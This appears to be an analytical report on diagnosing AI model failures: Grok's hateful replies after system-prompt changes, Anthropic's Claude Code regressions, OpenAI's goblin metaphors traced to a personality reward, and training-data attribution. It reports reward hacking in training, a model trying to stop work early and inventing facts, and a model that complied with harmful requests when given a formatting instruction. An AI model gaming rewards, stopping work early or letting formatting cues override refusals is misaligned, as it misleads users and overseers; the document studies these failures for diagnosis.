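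Other critics pointed to a separate instruction that xAI had added to Grok's public system prompt over the weekend before the incident, which told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The best evidence that such changes affected Grok comes from a *New York Times* test, summarized in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but named the left when given the July one. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and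 Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), so the prompts gave xAI only rough control over Grok's answers.

The *Times* asked survey questions, with no hateful thread for Grok to imitate, so its test doesn't establish what caused the praise of Hitler. The timing slightly favours xAI's explanation, because the "politically incorrect" line had been in place since the weekend and the Hitler replies came after the code update. But xAI also removed that line on 8 July, the day it switched off the bot, so comparing Grok before and after cannot separate the effects of the two sets of instructions. xAI could have separated them by replaying the threads with each set alone, with both and with neither. It did not publish failure rates, test threads or the number of runs, or say whether the "politically incorrect" line was present during the ablations.

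Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million public posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025, but found little trace of the July episode. An automatic filter flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09%. The researchers read these replies and found that they clustered where users had asked Grok to play a character or had themselves been abusive, and Grok had copied their tone. At least one dates from March, so Grok's abusive replies did not begin with the July update, although the retired lines may already have been in use. The filter found no identity attacks, even though the period includes 8 July. X had deleted many of the worst posts, and in July the researchers sampled only about 150 conversations per six-hour period. They call their toxicity rate a lower bound.

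### The users' share

Musk blamed compliance with users and xAI blamed instructions, and the same failure rates can support both. Suppose Grok writes hateful replies at these rates, which are invented:

| | Ordinary post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bad instruction | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| With the bad instruction | 0.5% | 8% |

The instruction applied to every thread during the 16 hours, so comparing that day's threads would not show its effect. Someone who compared them would find a failure rate of 8% after provocative posts and 0.5% after ordinary ones, and would blame the people posting. An engineer who replayed the provocative threads would get 8% with the instruction and 0.5% without it, and would blame the instruction.

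The two causes together raise the rate by 7.9 percentage points, from 0.1% to 8%. Each adds only 0.4 points by itself, so the remaining 7.1 points come from their interaction.

The users' share of the 7.9-point rise depends on which cause the analyst removes first. If the analyst removes the provocative post first, the rate falls from 8% to 0.5%, so users account for 7.5 points (95% of the rise) and the instruction for the remaining 0.4. If the analyst removes the instruction first, it accounts for 7.5 points and users for only 0.4 (5%).

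Epidemiologists meet this problem when they divide cases of a disease among risk factors. The shares depend on the order in which they remove the factors but the sum does not, as Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, explain. One solution is to average over every possible order. In game theory this average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players. Here it gives users and the instruction the same share:

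(7.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 3.95 points each

The even split is a convention that comes from giving both orders equal weight, and no experiment on Grok could show that some other weighting was the true one. The result also depends on how the analyst counts the causes. If the interaction needs all three of xAI's operative lines as well as the provocative post, an analyst could count four causes instead of two. The users' part of the 7.1 points would then fall from a half to a quarter, even though Grok's behavior would be the same. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses a different averaging rule, the Banzhaf value, for parts of a prompt. It gives equal weight to each combination of causes instead of each order. The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree when there are two causes, but with more, the shares can differ, and the Banzhaf shares need not add up to the total.

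The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to this kind of division in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974 (Lewontin, 2006). If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he argues, it is absurd to measure their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick.

On X the causes also affected each other. The question that led Grok to name Hitler appeared under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right network Gab, who was celebrating Grok's earlier replies. Without the bad instructions, Grok might not have written those replies, and fewer people might have tried to provoke more of them. Ferguson and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, in which a better diet prevents some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure. An analyst who treats the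 day's provocations as fixed will therefore underestimate the effect of the instructions.

xAI could repair the fault without calculating anyone's share. With the invented rates, deleting the instruction cuts failures after provocative posts from 8% to 0.5%.

### May 2025 and the published prompts

Two months earlier, in mid-May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. User steering was an unlikely explanation because the subject came up regardless of what people asked, and it appeared and disappeared too suddenly for retraining to be the cause. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Afterwards xAI promised tighter review of prompt changes and constant monitoring, *Grok's Fixation on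 South Africa* reports, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders match a change in behaviour to a change in the prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by the morning of 8 July, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI had linked the tilt to Grok's new instructions. A week later, xAI disclosed another fault in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI adjusted the prompt and posted the details on GitHub. A published prompt is also better evidence than Grok's own explanations. On 8 July, Grok attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's later account.

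The published prompt was less useful for explaining the Hitler replies. Outsiders could read its "politically incorrect" line, and some blamed it, but the retired lines entered through a separate code path, so the published prompt probably did not contain them. To catch such an addition, a company has to log the full text the model receives before each reply and compare it with the text the company intended to send.

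## Three product changes behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026

Grok's worst replies followed a single update and ended within a day. In spring 2026, Anthropic had to explain why users had complained for about seven weeks that its coding tool, Claude Code, was getting worse. The tool runs on a programmer's own computer, where a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands, sometimes for half an hour without supervision. Some users found it careless, some found it forgetful, and others said their usage allowances were running out too soon.

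According to Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), Anthropic initially implied that users were largely to blame for the problems. But on 23 April, the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to three changes it had made to the product layer and said the models' weights were not at fault.

| Change | Dates | Models | What users noticed |
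|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

### What each change did

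Claude models write out reasoning before they act, and the effort setting influences how much. More reasoning usually produces better work, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog and let them switch back, but most stayed on medium.

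This change ended on different dates for different types of account. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows high effort returning on 7 April for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay through an API key or a cloud platform. It returned for individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans on 22 April, according to Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.117. An analyst who used 7 April for everyone would find individual subscribers still complaining afterwards, and might wrongly conclude that the change had done no harm.

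The bug came from an attempt to save computation. Anthropic's servers cache the text they have already processed in a session. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so the server has to process the whole session again when the user sends another message. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that this could mean over 900,000 tokens (pieces of words) in an extreme case, a significant share of a user's allowance. Engineers therefore decided to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back.

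Because of a coding error, Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. The model's context still included its edits but no longer included its reasons for making them. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The deletions also prevented the server from reusing its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances drained so quickly.

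Anthropic added the length limits to the system prompt because Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose. The model was told to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released this change on the same day as the model, so a user who found Opus 4.7 disappointing that week could not tell whether the model or the prompt was responsible.

### Why the complaints looked like one decline

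A programmer who set effort to high and started a new session for every task would have noticed no change until 16 April. A colleague who kept the default settings and returned to the same session after lunch would have had weaker results from 4 March, and from 26 March the model would have lost track of earlier parts of the session. On a forum, their accounts would look like an inconsistent decline that affected only some people.

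An average can hide a fault that affects few sessions, as with the possible effect of memory in GPT-4o. If the bug raised the failure rate from 10% to 25% in 4% of sessions, the overall rate would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, which ordinary weekly variation could hide.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Complaints that a model has become stupid are common even when little has changed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called them constant in a 2024 podcast interview, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory that users had grown used to the tool and were noticing its flaws. Chance can produce the same impression. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*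 asked Claude several times for a plan for the same app, using new chats and the same model settings. The first plan was excellent, the next few were poor and the last was good again.

To separate the causes, analysts have to sort complaints by Claude Code version, effort setting, model, and whether the user had resumed an old session, because these determined which changes affected each user. The version is more informative than the date because people update at different times. Anthropic fixed the caching bug in version 2.1.101 on 10 April, but someone running an older version on 12 April could still have had it.

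Even the version is only a rough guide to a complaint's cause, because Anthropic's changelog lists 13 releases from 26 March to 10 April, most with many changes. Version 2.1.101 also fixed a bug that made some large sessions lose context when users resumed them, so a drop in complaints about forgetfulness after that release would not show which fix had helped. Besides the caching bug, another bug drained allowances by making some users' resumed sessions rebuild the cache from scratch. Version 2.1.90 fixed it on 1 April.

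### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the bug

Many of Anthropic's staff used a build of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public build. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One was an internal-only test of how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

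The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which an ordinary test of a coding task would not include. Anthropic called this a "corner case", but some users routinely worked that way. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reported having 11 idle sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones.

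Cache records were another possible source of evidence. In February, the Claude Code team said that it monitors how often requests reuse the cache and treats a low rate as an incident (quoted in Willison, 2026). The bug should have lowered that rate, but Anthropic does not mention an alert in its account. If the display change suppressed the bug in most sessions, the average rate may not have fallen far enough to trigger one.

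Users leave sessions idle themselves, so it was easy to blame their habits when allowances drained quickly. On 12 April, in reply to cmaster11 (2026), in *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage*, Cherny attributed the problem partly to long sessions that people resumed after a break. His second explanation, on Hacker News, was that some people were loading many skills (packaged instructions) or running many agents and background automations. Both habits do use up allowances, but users could not have known that the bug made resuming a session use much more of their allowance than before.

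Anthropic credits the breakthrough to people who used Claude Code's `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. These reports gave staff a session to examine, unlike a complaint that Claude "feels worse." In one Hacker News exchange, Cherny read five transcripts a user had submitted. The product's records showed high effort on every request, so the lower default effort could not have caused those failures.

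### Comparing Claude Code with the API

Claude Code gets its answers through Anthropic's API, which other programmers call directly. If the model weights had deteriorated, direct callers should have had worse answers too. This reasoning follows the logic of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Anthropic says it could "immediately confirm" that the API and the servers running the models were unaffected, but it doesn't say how it checked.

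Suppose analysts grade similar coding tasks from both groups by one fixed standard and find these failure rates, which are invented:

| | February | Late March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Direct API calls | 12% | 13% | +1 point |

The estimate for the product layer is

(16 − 10) − (13 − 12) = 5 percentage points.

The two groups can start from different failure rates because the method compares changes. The one-point rise among direct callers reflects whatever affected both groups, such as harder tasks or a server problem. If their failure rate had also risen by six points, the estimate for the product layer would be zero, and the weights or the servers would be the most likely causes.

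The calculation assumes that failure rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount if Anthropic had left Claude Code alone. This would be false if Claude Code users had taken on harder projects in March and direct callers had not, or if many frustrated programmers had moved from one group to the other. Analysts can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months, but even if they did, they might not have continued to.

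The comparison group must also have the same weights and servers but none of the product changes. That excludes users of the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, two other Anthropic products that the changes affected. It also excludes people who use Claude Code but pay through an API key, since the changelog shows that they had the medium default too. An analyst who sorted users by how they paid would put these people in the comparison group and underestimate the effect of the product changes.

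The same method works inside Claude Code. Analysts could compare resumed sessions with new ones before and after 26 March, or people on the default effort with people who had chosen high effort before and after 4 March. The method would not have worked well for the length limits, because they affected all three models in the table at once and were introduced alongside Opus 4.7.

### The 3% drop

Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the April investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, as xAI had done with Grok's instructions. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 performed 3% worse with the limits in place. Anthropic removed the limits in its next release. It says they hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so their effect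 alone may have been smaller.

A drop of 3% is easy to miss. If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks under one prompt and 77% of another 500 under a second, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Running more evaluations makes a real drop easier to detect but also produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a harmless prompt line has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent evaluations. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks, the margin of error or how many evaluations showed no drop. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed the same result, and removing one line was an easy precaution.

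According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a Reddit user reported that instructions similar to the length limits remained in the prompt after the announced removal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and thought the output improved. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script also countered several of the model's other habits, so the improvement can't be attributed to the length limits alone.

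Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% overall fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 3% drop measured for one prompt line on one evaluation, because it covers several measures and possibly several causes.

### What users found in their own logs

Claude Code stores transcripts on the user's computer, so customers could look for the causes themselves. In early April, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects her to the account that posted it. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a report posted by Ben Vanik, gives the same totals. Claude wrote that report from what Vanik describes as his own data.

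According to the report, the cause was a reduction in the model's reasoning. It estimates that the median length of a reasoning block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month. The model also began reading much less of the surrounding code before editing files.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
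| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort falls to medium |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before any of Anthropic's three changes. The data end on 1 April, so they cover less than a week of the caching bug and none of the period with length limits. InfoQ writes that the reported symptoms "align closely with the three causes", but these logs could not contain evidence about the length limits.

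Vanik's report also points to early March, when Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that this affected only the display and that transcripts without visible reasoning had probably misled the analysis. His objection has some merit for March, when the report had to estimate the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block. It does not explain the February decline, because all the reasoning was visible until 4 March. Cherny attributed that decline to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and to the medium default, which came too late to have caused it.

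The five transcripts that Cherny read also suggest that adaptive thinking was a cause. The model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a software service, and it was correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. But five transcripts from one user cannot establish how common the problem was, and that user reported similarly poor results after turning adaptive thinking off. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that Laurenzo's team saw no improvement at maximum effort, which would make the medium default an unlikely cause of their trouble.

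Anthropic's account of 23 April does not mention adaptive thinking. The comparison with the API might not have revealed harm from it either. The feature was in use before March, and if direct API callers were using it too, any harm would appear in both groups rather than as a difference between them.

Changes in Vanik's work may also explain part of the decline. The largest weekly fall, from 21.8 files per edit to 6.3, happened during the period that the report treats as good, so the measure probably depends heavily on the task. In early March Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at once to running at least five or ten, across ten projects. The report's most striking figure is that a script for catching the model trying to stop work early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such incidents, so the earlier zero may only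 mean that it was not yet running.

Anthropic and Laurenzo agreed that the model had begun reasoning less. Anthropic could use account settings and compare many users, which Laurenzo could not do. The logs covered February, which Anthropic's explanation left out. Replaying the same earlier tasks at the same effort, with adaptive thinking on and off, would have tested the remaining disagreement well, but neither side published such a test.

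### Changes to how Anthropic releases updates

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build, which should make faults like the caching bug easier to notice. For any change that might make the model less capable, it will add a gradual rollout and a soak period to watch the change before releasing it more widely. If Anthropic assigns the early users at random, the gradual rollout also works as an A/B test, so engineers no longer have to assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the change.

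Anthropic will now run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, along with further line-by-line ablations. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the company's code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on the changes that had introduced the caching bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug with that extra context and Opus 4.6 did not.

None of these measures specifically requires a test that leaves a session idle for an hour. A Hacker News commenter recalled that Anthropic had promised quality evaluations "in more places" after an earlier set of faults in September 2025, and asked why those evaluations had not caught the caching bug or the length limits.

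## How OpenAI traced goblin metaphors to a training reward

Anthropic's three faults were all in the product layer. In the same months, OpenAI was investigating why its models kept mentioning goblins, and eventually traced the cause to training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation, which began in November 2025. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, because a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless.

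These users complained about the model's tone, and OpenAI does not report that any of them mentioned goblins. Their feedback prompted the search, but a colleague who had happened to notice the word "goblin" suggested searching for it.

### The Nerdy personality

A few months later, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Each personality added instructions to the system prompt, and Nerdy's told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

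Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives a relative rate:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins per response as all the others.

Drug-safety researchers use the same comparison to look for unknown side effects in the reports that doctors and patients send in. They call it disproportionality analysis. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set it out as a table of counts:

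| | Reports of the side effect | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* | *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

Two common measures are

proportional reporting ratio = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

reporting odds ratio = (*a* / *c*) ÷ (*b* / *d*) = *ad* / *bc*

The figure of 78 is like a proportional reporting ratio, except that it is based on mentions rather than responses, and one response can contain several mentions. A proportional reporting ratio is close to the odds ratio when the event is rare. If 8% of Nerdy responses contained a goblin and the proportional reporting ratio was 78, the odds ratio would be about 85.

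A company could apply the method to its complaints. Suppose Nerdy users send 100 complaints, 6 of them about strange creatures, and everyone else sends 9,900, of which 60 are about creatures. The reporting odds ratio is (6 × 9,840) / (94 × 60), or about 10.5. With so few reports the uncertainty is large. The usual 95% interval, which *Integrated pharmacovigilance assessment of drug-associated cholangitis* (2026) uses to screen drugs for a link with bile-duct inflammation, is

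exp(ln(*ad*/*bc*) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*))

and here it runs from 4.4 to 24.8. Analysts commonly take a result as worth following up if there are at least three reports and the whole interval lies above 1, so this one qualifies. Now suppose a popular post about goblins prompts six more Nerdy users to complain about them. The ratio doubles to 20.9, although the model has not changed.

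Cutroneo and colleagues call this notoriety bias, and most of the other biases they list have a counterpart in chatbot complaints.

| Bias | In drug reports | A chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Notoriety | Publicity about a side effect prompts more reports of it | A screenshot goes viral |
| Competition, or masking | Familiar side effects crowd out rare ones | Complaints about an outage crowd out complaints about wording |
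| Confounding by indication | The patients who get the drug were already at higher risk | The users who pick Nerdy already talk about fantasy games |
| Co-prescription | A second drug, often taken with the first, causes the harm | Nerdy users also write custom instructions asking for jokes |
| Channeling | Doctors give newer drugs to sicker patients | Users take their hardest tasks to the newest model |
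| Poor data quality | Duplicate reports inflate the count | One user sends the same complaint five times |

OpenAI avoided some of these biases by counting words in ChatGPT's responses instead of counting complaints. It also knew how many responses each personality had produced. Drug databases usually lack the equivalent figure, the number of people who took the drug, which is one reason Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating these ratios as measures of risk. But OpenAI's ratio could still be biased by who chose the Nerdy personality and what they used it for.

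### Why the concentration did not settle the cause

A ratio of 78 could come from any of the three layers. People who choose a nerdy personality may play fantasy games and bring up goblins themselves, which would be user steering. The system prompt may be responsible, because a model told to be playful might mention goblins regardless of its training. Or training may have taught the model that goblins are a good way to sound nerdy, in which case an older model would have mentioned them far less to the same users under the same prompt.

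OpenAI argues that if the goblin metaphors came from a broad internet trend, they would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That is a good argument against a trend among all users, but it doesn't rule out that users who chose the Nerdy personality liked goblins more. Engineers could have tested this with counterfactual replay, by regenerating replies to Nerdy users' messages under the default personality, then under the Nerdy prompt with an older model. OpenAI does not report such a test.

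OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which provided a rough test of whether users were causing the goblin metaphors. Most Nerdy users presumably switched to another personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking used words like "goblin" less often. If the users' own messages had been the main cause, the metaphors would have continued under the other personalities. If the Nerdy prompt had caused the whole difference between Nerdy users and other users, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. A smaller fall would mean that the users caused some of the difference.

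Removing the prompt could not separate its effect from that of training, because OpenAI had trained the model to respond to that prompt. OpenAI suspected training because goblin metaphors had become more common from one model to the next.

### The reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare model replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the replies that contained either word.

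Comparing replies to the same task removes the effect of the topic. Replies to a request for a dungeon game mention goblins more often than replies to a tax question, and they may also score higher for playfulness. A comparison across tasks could therefore show a link between goblins and higher scores even if the word itself had no effect on the score.

A slight preference can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. If each step raised the odds of a goblin metaphor by 1%, 300 steps would raise them almost twentyfold.

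In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed that rewarding particular words is enough to create such a habit. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an AI judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the reply contained certain words. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the bonus at around step 116. By the end of training, it scored 27.3 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. When the bonus rewarded self-praise instead, the habit appeared at about step 478.

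The researchers explain the difference with their own odds ratio, which compares how often each habit appeared in successful and unsuccessful replies early in training. The ratio was 1.09 for the words and 0.53 for self-praise, so ordinary training pressure discouraged self-praise but not the words. Because a goblin metaphor rarely spoils an answer, training probably did little to discourage it either.

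OpenAI's comparison has a weakness that the experiment avoids, because replies that mention goblins may be funnier throughout and the reward may have favoured the humour. *RATE* (2024) found that comparing the scores of texts with and without a feature often gives a substantially wrong estimate of the feature's causal effect. It instead has a language model rewrite each text to change only that feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. Both rewrites contain the same side effects, such as corrected typos, so these cancel out when the researchers compare the two scores. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews this way cost about $60, so OpenAI could have afforded to test goblin metaphors with the same method.

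*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to look for such preferences without a predefined list. Using 50 pairs of replies, it identified six suspected biases in one reward model, including a preference for prestigious-sounding language. A tool like this might have found the preference for creatures before a staff member noticed the word.

OpenAI also doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. If there were 21 datasets, the reward favoured the creature words in 16 of them, and a reward with no preference would reach 16 or more by chance about once in 75 audits. This would be only moderate evidence, because Codex was searching several rewards for one that stood out. The same proportion across 210 datasets would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

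### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward explained why the model mentioned goblins more often under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from responses without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked how often these mentions appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A similar proportional rise can still mean very different numbers of goblins. In an invented example, the goblin rate rises from 1% to 8% of responses under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.16% without it. Both rates rise eightfold, so the Nerdy rate is 50 times the other before and after training. An analyst who looked only at that ratio would see no effect of training.

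OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the rate of goblin metaphors also rose without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred beyond that prompt. This is the most likely explanation, but a second cause acting on both conditions, such as another reward that favored playful metaphors, would also make the two rates rise together. A training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report one.

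Such transfer does not always happen. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and tested them under others. When they trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed largely confined to that prompt, where the word's rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. The habit spread much more when they trained with "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to a model's normal character. One model trained this way used the word in 56.0% of replies under the training prompt and 39.4% under others.

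Earlier training mattered too. Averaged over three role-playing prompts, models trained only under those prompts used "goblin" in 63.8% of replies under them and 0.4% of replies elsewhere. For models first trained to use the word with no system prompt, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%. The first stage alone had produced 46.4% outside the role-playing prompts, so the later stage added about 22 points there. If ChatGPT's default character had already started using the word, further Nerdy training could therefore have spread it more easily. Zhao and colleagues taught the word by example instead of by reward, so their result makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't test it directly.

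OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then carried the habit into later models:

1. The reward favours playful replies, and some of those contain goblins.
2. The model writes more replies with goblins during training.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitation.
4. The newly trained model becomes more comfortable with the word, and its replies may provide the next set of examples.

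This loop could continue after the original reward was removed. If the examples were used to train the next model without the Nerdy prompt attached, that model could also use goblin metaphors outside the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search supports the third step, but OpenAI does not report how many examples it found, how many came from Nerdy training, or how often the same words appeared in the data for older models.

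### GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality

GPT-5.5 provided a useful check because OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. It started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. Neither the Nerdy prompt nor the users who chose that personality could have caused GPT-5.5's use of these words.

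The increase also appeared outside OpenAI's products. Arena, a site where people compare models, plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in its own traffic, according to a post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Arena added no instruction about creatures, so ChatGPT's product layer probably didn't cause the increase. Arena's plot and the ChatGPT figures are good evidence that the habit was in the weights. They are weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward caused it, because any fault in the training data that GPT-5.5 inherited would have had the same effect.

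OpenAI could not quickly retrain GPT-5.5, so it instructed Codex never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It became public a few days before the explanation, when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub.

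Outsiders immediately began to guess at the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested several GPT models by sending them short prompts through the API, ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The article took the results as evidence against a training cause and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes triggered the habit. But if a word appears in 1% of replies, ten attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. Several of the prompts also demanded a one-word answer, which left no room for a metaphor.

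OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it did both, a later model without goblins would not show which change had worked. OpenAI does not explain why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. It also does not break down the 175% rise after GPT-5.1 by personality, so the evidence linking that first rise to the Nerdy reward comes from OpenAI's later findings with GPT-5.4.

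### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

OpenAI could trace the goblin metaphors relatively easily because it could search for the word "goblin". Anthropic had a harder task in 2026, when it assessed its models' behaviour in a set of cybersecurity incidents and could not identify a single root cause for the models' biased reasoning. Researchers are developing methods that search training data for the source of a behaviour, rather than for a particular word, and then retrain the model to check whether they found the right source.

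Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that refused a harmful request when it came alone but often complied when it came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The model picked up this behavior during direct preference optimization, a training stage in which it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected.

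The researchers represented the habit as a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They took 150 requests that the model had refused before this stage and complied with afterwards. For each one, they ran both replies through the earlier model and subtracted the refusal's average activations from those of the harmful reply. The mean of these differences is a vector *b*. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's activations from the accepted reply's to get a vector *d*, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched:

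similarity = (*b* · *d*) / (|*b*| |*d*|)

A pair with a score near 1 pushes the model towards the habit, and a pair with a negative score pushes it away. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

To find out whether these pairs had caused the habit, the researchers changed the data and repeated the training stage from the same starting point. They then tested each model on 120 new requests.

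| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "accepted" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the 4 worst of the 20 models that wrote the replies | 84% |

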